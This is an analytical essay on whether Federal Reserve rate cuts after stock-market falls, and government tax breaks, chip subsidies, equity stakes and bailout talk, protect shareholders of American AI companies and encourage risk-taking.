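Since the mid-1990s the Fed has tended to cut interest rates after large falls in American share prices. Its records suggest that it did so mainly because falling shares threatened the economy, and there is little sign that it reacted more strongly than the economic outlook justified. The cuts give shareholders some protection whatever the Fed's motive, but it is much less certain that shareholders take more risk as a result.

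### What the Fed does after shares fall

Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen (2020), in *The Economics of the Fed Put*, measured how much more or less shares returned than safe Treasury bills between one FOMC meeting and the next. They left out the day of each meeting and the day before, when news about the Fed could have moved shares. In the worst fifth of these periods from 1994 to 2008, shares lost about 8 per cent on average, and the Fed cut its policy rate by an average of 1.19 percentage points over roughly the next year. A 10 per cent fall predicted a cut of 0.32 points at the next meeting and 1.27 points after a year. Rises in share prices mostly did not predict changes in the policy rate. Before 1994 the Fed showed no tendency to cut after falls.

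The policy rate was near zero for most of the period from 2009 to 2016, so it can't show whether the pattern continued. Share prices suggest that it may have. Both before and after the end of 2008, shares that had just had their worst five-day losses gained about 0.3 per cent a day in the alternate weeks when Fed news tends to reach investors.

A weakening economy could cause both the falls in share prices and the rate cuts. Rigobon and Sack (2003), summarised by Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, tried to isolate the effect of shares by using changes in volatility. When shocks specific to the stock market make share prices unusually volatile, more of the joint movement of shares and interest rates must come from rates responding to shares. Rigobon and Sack estimated that a 5 per cent fall in the market lowers the policy rate by 0.14 percentage points at the next meeting.

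Their data covered 1985 to 1999, including October 1987, when shares lost about a fifth of their value in a day and the Fed eased monetary policy. Furlanetto (2011) found that this one crash strongly affects the estimate. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen applied the same method to 1994–2008 and found that a 5 per cent fall in share prices lowered the interest rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

They believe the method misses most of the Fed's response in those years. It uses daily prices, so it detects only the cuts that investors foresee at once, whereas after 1994 the Fed eased gradually and by more than investors expected. That is plausible, but it is a problem for the masking claim. If the size of the cuts kept surprising investors, they were underestimating the Fed's help and had no reason to overpay for shares because of it.

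Zhou and Sornette, who had found that the Fed's rate followed the S&P 500, later worked with other researchers to extend the comparison to Treasury yields. In *The US stock market leads the Federal funds rate and Treasury bond yields*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2011) compared every change in the S&P 500 from August 2000 to February 2010 with every change in interest rates, at all possible delays. They searched for the sequence of delays that best matched the two series, then averaged over many sequences that fit nearly as well to limit the effect of random noise. To test the result, they shuffled the data about 1,000 times and checked how often chance alone produced an equally long delay.

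Share prices again moved before the Fed's interest rate did. But yields on Treasury bonds with maturities of up to 20 years, which the Fed does not set, also followed share prices. Bond investors were not trying to rescue shareholders, so the Fed's delay in following share prices is weak evidence that it was trying to rescue them.

### The stock market in the Fed's minutes

Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen studied what Fed policymakers discussed, because timing alone can't show why the Fed cut interest rates. They searched the minutes of 184 FOMC meetings from 1994 to 2016 for phrases such as "stock market" and "equity prices", and found 975 mentions. Shares came up about a seventh as often as inflation and a third as often as employment or unemployment. In the two decades before the mid-1990s, policymakers rarely discussed shares, except after the 1987 crash.

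The researchers read every passage and classified its tone as positive if it described rising shares and negative if it described falling shares. They had separate categories for a flat market, hypothetical movements and unclear cases. The average meeting had 1.8 negative mentions, and a 10 per cent fall in shares added about 6.4 more.

Negative mentions of the stock market predicted interest-rate cuts. An extra 2.6 negative mentions, a typical variation from meeting to meeting, were associated with a total cut of 0.32 percentage points. Positive mentions did not predict rate rises. Negative mentions also predicted cuts when the researchers counted only policymakers' remarks and ignored their staff's summaries. This makes coincidence less likely, since the people setting the rate were themselves talking about the falls.

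Their most common reason was the wealth effect, the tendency of people to spend more when their shares rise in value and less when they fall. It accounted for 213 mentions, or 22 per cent of the total. Altogether, 38 per cent of mentions described shares as driving the economy, and only 8 per cent treated them as a forecast of it. Another 38 per cent just reported what the market had done. More than 70 per cent of the policymakers' own remarks described shares as a driver of the economy.

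The wealth effect is large enough to matter to a central bank. In the third quarter of 2007, American households held $17.8 trillion of shares, and the economy produced $14.5 trillion a year. A 10 per cent fall in share prices would have cost households $1.78 trillion. If they cut their spending by 4 cents for each dollar lost, a typical estimate, consumption would have dropped by $71 billion, or about 0.5 per cent of national output. Companies would then have invested less because their sales had fallen.

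The Fed writes its minutes for publication, so they may cite worry about consumers because it is a more respectable reason than worry about shareholders. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen therefore also read 373 remarks about shares by Alan Greenspan, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen in the full transcripts, which the Fed releases after five years. Of these remarks, 43 per cent described shares as a driver of the economy and 15 per cent as a predictor. Some of Greenspan's remarks implied that shares affected policy directly, without explaining how, and others showed reluctance to admit any such influence.

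Policymakers have sometimes set out to raise share prices. Richard Fisher, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, said in 2016 that the Fed had brought forward "an enormous rally in order to accomplish a wealth effect". His remark supports the level claim, at least as a description of the Fed's aims, but it concerns creating a rally rather than stopping a fall.

### Whether the Fed overreacts

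If the Fed were using concern for the economy as a pretext for rescuing investors, its forecasts might become too gloomy whenever shares fell. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen tested this by comparing the Fed staff's forecasts with those of private economists and with what later happened. The table shows the change associated with a 10 per cent fall in shares.

| | Economic growth over a year | Unemployment rate |
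|---|---|---|
| Fed staff forecasts, 1994–2012 | −0.96 points | +0.47 points |
| Private forecasts, 1994–2016 | −0.88 points | +0.54 points |
| Actual outcome, 1994–2016 | −0.97 points | +0.62 points |

The Fed's staff revised their forecasts by about as much as private economists did, and by no more than events justified. A second survey of private economists showed slightly smaller revisions. The revised forecasts also account for most of the Fed's response to falling shares. Adding them to an equation for the policy rate reduced the separate effect of falling shares by 69 per cent and left it statistically insignificant.

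This weakens the charge that the Fed bails out investors, but the comparison concerns forecasts, and a central bank with accurate forecasts can still cut rates too far. The equation describes how the Fed usually responds to a worse outlook but doesn't test whether that response is the right size. The Fed also cut rates when its growth forecasts worsened but didn't raise them by a similar amount when the forecasts improved, which Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen consider consistent with the low and stable inflation of the time.

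They also separated falls caused by bad news about growth from falls caused by a rise in the equity risk premium, which happens when investors become more nervous. The Fed cut interest rates after both. Cutting rates after investors become nervous looks more like a rescue, although households that lose money in a panic may reduce their spending just as much as those that lose it because of bad news about growth.

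The Fed's motive doesn't matter much to a shareholder. If a crash reliably leads to lower interest rates, shareholders have a kind of insurance, even if the Fed is thinking only about consumer spending. The published version of *The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2021) finds little overreaction by the Fed "in an ex post sense", meaning after shares have fallen. That finding doesn't cover whether the expectation of help encourages risk-taking beforehand.

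### Four changes of course

Irwin lists four years in this century when trouble in financial markets led the Fed to ease or to hold back from raising rates.

| Year | Trouble in markets | The Fed's response | Recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | The Nasdaq had halved since March 2000 | Cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during the year | Began in March 2001 |
| 2007 | Mortgage lending markets seized up in August | Cut its rate from 5.25% to 4.25% by December | Began in December 2007 |
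| 2016 | The S&P 500 fell about 10% in six weeks | Put off further rate rises until December | None |
| 2019 | The S&P 500 had fallen almost 20% in late 2018 | Stopped raising rates, then cut three times | None before the pandemic |

Recessions were close when the Fed cut interest rates in 2001 and 2007, so ordinary economic grounds justified the cuts, and those of 2001 did not stop technology shares from falling further. The other two cases are harder to judge because no recession followed. The Fed may have protected investors from a fall that would not have harmed the economy, or its change of course may have prevented that harm.

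At the March 2016 FOMC meeting, the Fed's vice chair, Stanley Fischer, came close to endorsing the Fed put. He said that nobody welcomed being accused of providing one, but that "in extremis, there may be a need for such a put", because stabilising the economy might require stabilising the markets. *Kites and Quails* (Bonomi and Uppal, 2024) quotes his remarks from the transcript.

The list includes only occasions when the Fed changed course, so it can't show how reliable the put is. In 2022, for example, the Fed kept raising rates while shares fell. The main difference was inflation. Irwin points out that inflation was below the 2 per cent target in 2016 and 2019, which made it easy for the Fed to change course. By late November 2026 it had been above target for nearly six years, and he expected another rate rise in December despite a bad month for AI shares. The economist Tim Duy told him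 that the fall in markets would have to become much more severe to prevent further rises in January and March.

### How expected help could hide risk

Suppose an investor has $100 and is willing to lose $40 in a crash. If shares could fall by 40 per cent, the investor can buy $100 of them. If the investor expects the Fed to limit the fall to 25 per cent, borrowing another $60 to buy $160 of shares seems just as safe, because a quarter of $160 is also $40. But if help doesn't come and shares fall by the full 40 per cent, the loss is $64, and the lender may demand repayment just when the shares are hardest to sell. The masking claim would work this way in practice, because the extra debt adds a danger that the investor doesn't notice.

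The economists Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole argued in 2012 that such risk-taking is collective. The Fed has no reason to cut interest rates for the whole country to save one overstretched bank, but it has to cut if most banks are overstretched, because their failure would cause a deep recession. A bank is therefore safer when it takes the same risk as other banks, and a cautious bank gives up profits in good years for protection it may not need. Investors who borrow to buy shares in the same few AI companies could create a similar problem. Investors who own those shares without debt are less likely to, since nobody can force them to sell.

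Bonomi and Uppal describe a more deliberate version. In their model, the central bank wants to set the rate that best suits the economy, but it also wants to avoid losses for large financial institutions that have prepared for a different rate. In a simple case it chooses

r = (1 − α)ω + αx

where ω is the rate that suits the economy, x is the rate that institutions have prepared for and α is the weight on their losses. If the economy needs a rate of 5 per cent, institutions have prepared for 3 per cent and α is a quarter, the central bank sets 4.5 per cent. Institutions that profit from low rates can exploit this. If they arrange their investments for 2 per cent instead, the central bank sets 4.25 per cent.

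Only institutions large enough to affect the central bank's decision can gain in this way, so the model applies better to big banks than to ordinary shareholders. Bonomi and Uppal propose appointing a central banker who cares less about financial institutions than society does. The institutions themselves may benefit, because a central banker they can't pressure has less reason to be vague about future interest rates.

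Gideon Bornstein and Guido Lorenzoni argued that expected help from the central bank does not necessarily encourage too much risk. When people with large debts cut their spending in a slump, other people lose income and jobs. Borrowers ignore this harm when they take on debt, so without help from the central bank they borrow too much. If the central bank cuts rates enough to keep everyone else in work, the borrowers' cutbacks do much less damage to others. People may borrow more because they expect the rate cut, but their borrowing is no longer excessive in the same sense.

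This is a good reason not to withhold rate cuts merely because investors foresee them, but it depends on the central bank being able to cut when the slump comes, and high inflation can prevent that. The argument also concerns the welfare of society as a whole, so easing could be the right policy even if some shareholders have overestimated how much it will help them.

### The evidence on borrowing

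Investors have known about the Fed put for a long time. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found 222 articles about it in the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal up to 2018. The first appeared on 7 February 2000, about a month before the Nasdaq peaked. The number jumped in 2007 and 2018, soon after Bernanke and Jerome Powell became chair, as investors wondered whether the new chair would protect them. This suggests that investors never fully trusted the put.

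The put creates moral hazard only if investors who know about it respond by taking more risk. Adrian and Shin (2014), whose work Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen use, modelled banks that aim to keep their possible losses at a fixed proportion of their own capital. If markets become safer, such banks borrow until they face as much risk as before, like the investor who borrowed $60. Between 2001 and 2012, eight large American banks did borrow more when their measured risk fell, but only about half as much as the model predicted.

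Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen looked for the same behaviour across the economy. They compared borrowing with the volatility implied by share options, which falls when investors feel safe. Up to and during the financial crisis, broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and for clients, borrowed more when implied volatility was low. The link was no longer statistically significant when the years after the crisis were included, perhaps because of stricter regulation. In the financial sector as a whole and among households, debt was higher relative to net worth when implied volatility was high, as happens automatically when assets lose value and debts stay the same.

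This is weak evidence on the Fed put in either direction. Markets can be calm because profits are steady, so a link between calm and borrowing wouldn't prove that faith in a rescue caused the borrowing. The lack of a link elsewhere doesn't rule out greater risk either, because investors can take more risk without borrowing, by moving from bonds into shares or from many companies into a few, and a small group's dangerous debts may not show up in totals for a whole sector. Option prices from March 2020 are more direct evidence that investors counted on help in a crash, but they concern corporate bonds and don't show how that confidence affected what investors did.

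The Fed's policymakers discussed the danger but did little about it. The minutes from 1994 to 2016 contain 70 passages about easy policy encouraging financial risk, most of them after the 2008 crisis. The minutes show how many policymakers hold a view with words such as "most", "several" and "a few", and they attribute this worry to "many" only once and never to "most". Of 2,102 votes between 1994 and 2018, 25 were dissents that raised this concern and favoured tighter policy. Many of these came from two regional bank presidents, Thomas Hoenig in 2010 and Esther George in 2013. Another ten dissenters complained that the Fed was overreacting to financial markets. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen conclude that fear of moral hazard probably did not stop the Fed from cutting interest rates, though they have no measure of how much it should have.

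### Warsh on asset prices

Kevin Warsh, who now runs the Fed, has been one of its sharpest critics on this point. In a CNBC interview in July 2016, he said its policymakers looked "asset price dependent", more than dependent on economic data. He complained that when the stock market fell at the beginning of that year, they decided they had better not do anything.

As chair, Warsh still wants the Fed to watch asset prices. In June 2026 he called market prices "probably the most important source of information to guide central bankers" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026). He objects to investors spending their time guessing what the Fed will do. Their guesses then determine prices, and the Fed learns from those prices only what it has already told investors. In July he said that investors were learning to "play the ball, not the referee" (Hoffman, Kitco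 News, 2026).

Warsh developed the point in *In Our Time* (2026), his August speech at the Jackson Hole conference. He said the Fed should consider the level and change of asset prices among other signals, but should not "indulge a regime" in which investors look mainly to the Fed for their next trade. He called the result a hall of mirrors, in which the Fed and investors watch each other and both miss changes in the economy. He argued that the worst harm falls on people without financial assets, who suffer from the inflation or unemployment that follows a mistake.

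These views don't end the Fed put, because a central bank that treats share prices as information about the economy will still tend to cut interest rates after a severe fall. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found that the Fed had done roughly this since the mid-1990s. Warsh also left room for unconventional measures in "genuine crises".

He may be more willing than his predecessors to tighten policy when markets are strong. At his June press conference he said that policy was somewhat restrictive for housing, but that he would struggle to call it restrictive for financial markets. When the Fed raised its rate in September, Roytburg reports, he again said that broad financial conditions were hardly restrictive, and that the committee had therefore "removed a dose of accommodation". High inflation was reason enough for the rise, so one decision doesn't establish a new pattern. But if the Fed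 regularly raised rates when markets boomed and cut them when markets slumped, it would limit shareholders' gains as well as their losses.

Warsh has declined to publish his own interest-rate forecasts or commit to a rule for how the Fed will respond to events, so investors have no official guide to how far shares would have to fall before the Fed stepped in. They can still reasonably expect help in a crash that threatens jobs and spending, but have much less reason to expect it if the losses are confined to AI companies while inflation remains high.

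## Government spending, tax breaks and stakes in AI companies

Direct government support for American AI and chip companies is small compared with what the largest AI investors spend, and the biggest part of it, tax relief, mostly lets companies pay tax later. Budget deficits can raise profits more, but they help companies in general, and it is hard to trace how much of the benefit reaches AI companies. A government promise to cover AI companies' losses, which the White House has ruled out, could be worth far more to their shareholders.

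### Deficits and company profits

Some investors credit large deficits with keeping American profits high, and share prices with them. They rely on an accounting identity that the economists Jerome Levy and Michał Kalecki worked out separately in the first half of the twentieth century:

Profits = investment − household saving + government deficit + current-account surplus + dividends

Profits here are after tax, and investment excludes spending that only replaces worn-out equipment. The current-account surplus is roughly exports minus imports. The United States imports more than it exports, so its surplus term is negative.

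The identity follows from the fact that investment needs an equal amount of saving. If an economy uses some of its output to build a factory, somebody has not consumed all of their income. Companies save the profits they don't pay out as dividends. A government in deficit saves less than nothing, and foreigners save whatever the country borrows from them. Therefore

Investment = household saving + (profits − dividends) − government deficit − current-account surplus

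Moving everything except profits to the other side gives the first equation.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Investment is 5, household saving 4, the government deficit 6, the current-account deficit 4 and dividends 6. Profits are then 5 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 6 = 9. If the government raises its deficit to 8 and the other terms stay the same, profits rise 22 per cent to 11.

The other terms rarely stay the same. If the government cuts taxes by 2 and households save the money or spend it on imports, profits are still 9. In 2020 the American deficit grew by about $2 trillion, but profits rose far less, largely because household saving roughly doubled. Baker, Farrokhnia and colleagues found that households spent only 25 to 30 cents of each dollar within three months of receiving their first pandemic payment (*Income, Liquidity, and the Consumption Response to the 2020 Economic Stimulus Payments*,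 2023).

Profits can also affect deficits. In a recession, profits fall, companies pay less tax and the deficit grows. The identity still holds in that case, so a chart of deficits and profits can't show which caused the other.

Deficits also tend to raise interest rates. The Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb is that rates rise by 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of public debt relative to output. If the deficit were larger by 2 per cent of output for ten years, debt would rise by almost 20 points and interest rates by about 0.4 points. On Gormsen and Lazarus's estimate of how shares respond to pure discounting, that would lower share prices by 7 or 8 per cent. Even if profits rose by 22 per cent, higher interest rates would wipe out about two-fifths of shareholders' gain.

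### How AI spending raises reported profits

Investment is also part of the identity, so the AI building boom raises profits even without government help. Accounting rules make the rise look larger at first, because the seller of a chip books the revenue at once while the buyer spreads the cost over several years.

Suppose a chipmaker spends $30 making chips and sells them to a hyperscaler for $100. The chipmaker reports a profit of $70 that year. The hyperscaler expects the chips to last five years, so it reports a cost of $20 a year. The table shows what happens if the hyperscaler buys the same amount every year, before counting any income from the chips.

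| Year | Chipmaker's profit | Hyperscaler's cost | Combined effect on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70 | $20 | +$50 |
| 2 | $70 | $40 | +$30 |
| 3 | $70 | $60 | +$10 |
| 4 | $70 | $80 | −$10 |
| 5 | $70 | $100 | −$30 |

From the fifth year, the chips must earn at least $30 a year to cover what they cost to make. Until then, combined profits may overstate the health of the business. If the hyperscaler stops buying after the third year, the combined effect drops from a gain of $10 to a loss of $60 in one year. An investor who compares share prices with profits early in a boom will therefore think shares are cheaper than they are, and could wrongly attribute the high profits to the government deficit.

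Some recent profits came from rising asset values rather than sales. An analysis quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026) found that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of non-operating income in the first quarter of 2026, mostly paper gains on assets that are hard to sell. By its estimate, this income raised total S&P 500 profits for the quarter by about 12 per cent. The profit identity excludes such gains, so a deficit can't produce them directly.

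### Payments to households

In 2020 and 2021 the US government sent households $814 billion in three rounds of payments, which averaged $1,643, $955 and $2,341. Greenwood, Laarits and Wurgler (2022), in *Stock Market Stimulus*, tested whether the money raised share prices when it arrived. Investors had known about the payments for days or weeks, so the money's arrival should not have affected prices.

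To find when people could invest the money, the researchers looked for the day when card spending in poorer areas jumped relative to spending in richer ones, and checked it against posts on an online forum about the payments. The dates were 13 April 2020, 30 December 2020 and 12 March 2021. They identified small investors' trades by price, since these trades usually get a price better by a fraction of a cent. They then sorted shares into five groups by how much of the trading came from small investors, and compared the top group with the bottom one.

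In the first round, the shares that small investors favoured beat the others by 10.6 per cent over three trading days and 14.5 per cent over fifteen. The second round had a similar effect over fifteen days, but the third and largest had none. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that professional investors may have learned to sell while small investors were buying, or that small investors spread their money across more companies.

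The market as a whole hardly moved around these dates. Surveys suggest that households put 10 to 15 per cent of the payments, or about $100 billion, into shares, which was well under 1 per cent of the market's value. When small investors' net purchases equalled 1 per cent of a company's value, its share price tended to rise by 2 to 4 per cent. That may overstate the effect of their buying, because small investors also tend to buy shares that are already rising. But even if the same relationship held for the whole market, the payments would have added less than 4 per cent. The gains were strongest in small, volatile companies with low share prices, so the payments probably did little for Microsoft or Nvidia.

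It is unclear how long the gains lasted, since the study followed prices for only three weeks. The published version, *Stock Market Stimulus* (Greenwood, Laarits and colleagues, 2023), did not establish a permanent effect but could not rule one out. *Uncovering Retail Trading in Bitcoin*, by Anantha Divakaruni and Peter Zimmerman, found that the American payments had a much smaller effect on Bitcoin, raising purchases made in dollars by 3.8 per cent and the price by 0.6 per cent.

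Hong Kong paid its permanent residents HK$10,000 each (about US$1,290), and more than half of them received the money on 6 July 2020. Trading and share prices rose sharply, especially in large companies. It is hard to tell how much of this the payments caused, because on the same day a Chinese state newspaper called for a "healthy bull market" and shares in Shanghai rose by more than 5 per cent. If the payments did contribute, the stronger rise in large companies would make them more relevant to technology giants.

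The announcement of the first American relief law had a far larger effect on share prices than the arrival of the money. The market rose by 17.3 per cent in the three days from 24 March 2020 as political obstacles to the law disappeared. The industries that had fallen furthest in the crash generally recovered most. The exceptions included aircraft makers and their contractors, which received generous help under the law, and coal, which had lobbied for aid and got none. Two industries are weak evidence, but the Fed's promise to buy bonds can't easily explain why they differed. Congress probably helped end the crash, which supports the postponement claim for fiscal as well as monetary help.

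### Tax relief for data-centre equipment

The 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, lets American companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income in the first year. Normally they would spread the deductions for a server over six tax years. The change delays tax payments on a profitable server but, unlike the long fall in corporate tax rates, doesn't reduce the total tax.

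At a tax rate of 21 per cent, a company that buys a $100 server saves $21 of tax under either system. The normal schedule spreads that saving over six years, with $4.20 in the first, while the immediate deduction gives the company all of it in the first year. Getting the money sooner is worth about $2.60 at a discount rate of 8 per cent. The gain in 2025 was smaller, because the old law would already have allowed companies to deduct 40 per cent immediately.

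The effect on companies' cash tax payments is much larger while their spending keeps growing, because each year's new deductions outweigh the tax due on older equipment. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), the interviewer cites a figure of $51 billion in tax breaks for Meta, Alphabet, Tesla and Amazon in 2025. The figure comes from the interviewee, Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank. It equals about 17 per cent of the roughly $300 billion of capital spending that the four companies reported that year. But some of the $51 billion came from other tax reliefs, and much of the rest is tax that the companies will pay later. Even if all $300 billion had gone on servers, the delay would have been worth less than $8 billion.

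Delaying tax also doesn't raise reported profits, because a company records the postponed tax as a cost straight away. Cash and profits can diverge widely. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported a one-off tax charge of almost $16 billion, even though it expected the new law to reduce its cash tax payments substantially. The charge arose because a separate minimum tax meant that Meta no longer expected to benefit from some of its stored-up deductions.

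Tax relief can still change what companies build. The earlier example of a $400 million data centre earning $98 million a year falls about $9 million short of breaking even at a discount rate of 8 per cent. The immediate deduction is worth about $10 million, just enough to make the project worthwhile. But if companies that have come to rely on the cash from the deduction cut their spending, their new deductions shrink while the tax deferred on older equipment still comes due, unless their profits have fallen too.

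### Chip subsidies and government stakes

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $50 billion for the American chip industry. Of this, $39 billion was to encourage companies to build factories and was available until the end of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, states that the Commerce Department had funded 49 projects at 24 companies by August 2026.

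In August 2025 the government began exchanging such grants for shares. It put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel and received about 10 per cent of the company. *Intel* (2025), an article on Investing.com, reports that $5.7 billion of this was grant money Intel had won but not yet received, and that $3.2 billion came from a programme for making secure military chips. Congress didn't have to approve new spending. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts thirty deals involving ownership that the government has announced since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion in total.

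Some of the 2026 deals are more closely related to AI. In May the Commerce Department signed letters of intent worth $2 billion with nine quantum-computing and chip companies. Electronics360's *The US government is now a quantum VC* (2026) notes that the department wants a stake in every one. In July it signed letters worth $874 million with seven companies in the AI supply chain, including GlobalFoundries and Extropic. Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* points out that these were not final agreements.

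The table compares these amounts with the $300 billion that Meta, Alphabet, Tesla and Amazon invested in 2025. Some of that money went into warehouses and car factories. The rows overlap because the Intel stake is one of the thirty deals and was funded with CHIPS Act money.

| Support | Amount ($ billion) | Compared with $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Tax breaks for the four companies, 2025 | 51 | 17% |
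| CHIPS Act money for factories, 2022–2026 | 39 | 13% |
| All government ownership deals since January 2025 | 26.7 | 9% |
| Intel stake | 8.9 | 3% |
| Quantum companies, letters of intent | 2.0 | 0.7% |
| AI supply chain, letters of intent | 0.9 | 0.3% |

Government stakes may affect share prices by more than the sums involved. Intel's shares rose by over 300 per cent in the year after the first report of talks about a government stake, and Fortune (2026) says there is "no doubt" that government involvement lifted many of the companies in which it invested. Investors rushed to guess which company would be next. Yet Intel's shareholders did not clearly gain from the exchange itself, because they gave up a tenth of the company for money that Intel could mostly have had as grants. In return, the government removed some conditions. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate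 stakes* (2026) reports that the government gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the resulting profits.

Intel's business also improved. The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* describes a new manufacturing process that reached large-scale production in January 2026, and orders from Microsoft and Amazon. If investors also believe that Washington won't let Intel fail, the rise in its share price fits the claim that government support masks risk, but nobody has measured how much of the rise came from that belief and how much from the better business. Intel's case is also weak evidence about companies like Alphabet, which have had no such deal with the government.

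OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, so the stake would be worth over $42 billion. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would put half the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund.

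Both plans would move wealth from shareholders to the public, the opposite of a subsidy. But a government that owns part of OpenAI has a reason to protect the company's value, and Axios says this could influence decisions about whether to restrict a new model. Existing shareholders would gain if such protection raised the company's value by at least 5.3 per cent, because their remaining 95 per cent would then be worth more than the whole company was before.

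### The argument over bailouts

At a conference in November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. A backstop is usually a loan guarantee. Suppose lenders want 9 per cent interest on a $100 billion loan for data centres, but would accept 5 per cent if the government promised to repay them should the borrower default. The borrower saves $4 billion a year, and the government pays nothing at first. If the borrower has a one-in-five chance of defaulting, and lenders would then recover only 40 per cent of their money from it, the guarantee has an expected cost to taxpayers of $12 billion, which is more than the Intel stake cost.

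Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", as quoted in Freezenet's *US Government Rejects AI Industry Bailout Request, Bubble Continues to Raise Concerns*. Quartz reported that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, usually an opponent of the administration, took the same position. The Nasdaq fell by about 2 per cent on the day of Sacks's statement. Investors were also reacting to a report of heavy job cuts, so the fall does not necessarily mean that they had been hoping for a rescue.

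Sacks reasoned that the country had at least five leading AI developers, and that others would replace any that failed. This is a good argument against rescuing one company, but a weaker one if they all get into trouble together, which is when Farhi and Tirole's theory predicts a rescue. Later that month, Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that the country must not go backwards.

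Scherer regards both officials' remarks as tests of public opinion. In his May 2026 report for the Open Markets Institute, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, he urges the government to prepare now to refuse bailouts. He told The Capitol Forum that the reasons for rescuing banks in 2008 don't apply to technology companies. Nvidia doesn't hold people's wages or lend small businesses the money to pay their staff. If an AI company fails, a bankruptcy court can sell its data centres to somebody else. He compares the boom with American railways in the 1870s, when a useful technology survived a ruinous crash.

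Scherer also warns of hidden bailouts, an idea from the law professor Cheryl Block. After an open rescue in 2001 failed to restore the airlines to health, regulators let them merge at the expense of customers, who faced higher prices and less choice. He expects military contracts and infrastructure spending to support AI companies in a similar way. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun, through measures that include tax credits, government purchases and help with exports. But it defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and most of these measures began while AI companies were raising money easily, so they are better described as ordinary subsidies.

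Banks, insurers and pension funds have lent heavily to AI projects, often through private credit funds, which is a difficulty for Scherer's position. He accepts that losses could spread to the whole financial system. He proposes keeping payments and ordinary lending going while investors take the losses, if necessary through a very fast bankruptcy in which bondholders become the owners overnight and shareholders get nothing. An investor who correctly predicts that the government will prevent a financial crisis could therefore still lose everything on AI shares. General Motors' shareholders lost their investment in 2009 even though the government kept the factories running.

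In *Bursting The AI Bubble Just Might Be Better For (Almost) Everyone*, the economist Dean Baker argues that the end of the boom could benefit most Americans because it would free workers and materials for more useful public projects. In the profit identity, a larger government deficit would replace the lost AI investment. Total profits might not fall, but builders and manufacturers would earn them instead of chipmakers. Baker admits that Congress spent too little after the crashes of 2000 and 2007, and that high unemployment could follow again.

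Baker (2026) would also prefer to stop the AI bubble early. In May, in *Bursting the AI Bubble*, he called for the Fed to rein it in, though he expected its new chair, Warsh, to put pleasing the president first. The Fed did raise interest rates in September, but mainly because of inflation.

The case for public support is strongest for chip factories. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* notes that Taiwan makes over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and that Intel is the only company based in the United States that can make them. A blockade or earthquake in Taiwan could halt the supply to American hospitals and armed forces as well as to AI companies. Intel's shareholders would receive only a small part of the benefit of a second source, so private investors may invest too little. Taking shares instead of giving grants also lets taxpayers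 profit. The Intel stake was worth about $36 billion in spring 2026, and the paper gain on it alone exceeded the cost of all thirty deals.

One successful investment doesn't show that the government is good at choosing companies. Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* objects to how fast the portfolio is growing and to its "murky legal authority". Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* raises similar legal doubts but warns against dismissing government investment in companies altogether. The security argument also gives holders of AI shares in general little reason to expect support. It justifies keeping a chip factory open, but the government can do that without protecting the owner's share price, let alone a software company's.

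### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia after reports about his private life raised questions of national security. The board at first declined to take him back. On Sunday 22 November President Trump publicly called for his return, and the next morning the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the vote followed an assessment involving senior government officials. Nvidia's shares opened 33 per cent higher at $165.57 (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The company has about 24 billion shares, so its value rose by roughly $1 trillion, more than thirty times the cost of all the government's ownership deals.

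Officials assured Nvidia's board that Huang's return posed no national security concern, and Trump said that the Justice Department had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. A private adviser could not have given these assurances. Official approval of its chief executive is valuable to Nvidia because the company needs the government's permission to sell its best chips in some countries. The government spent nothing and took on no risk, so this was not fiscal support in the usual sense.

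At least part of the jump would probably have happened even if the board had acted alone, because many investors, employees and customers wanted Huang back. Some of it may also reflect relief about the investigations. Investors may also have concluded that the president would step in whenever Nvidia was in serious trouble, and only this explanation would support the masking claim. Share prices can't show how much each contributed, because American markets were closed when Trump made his appeal on Sunday and opened on Monday moments after the board announced its decision.

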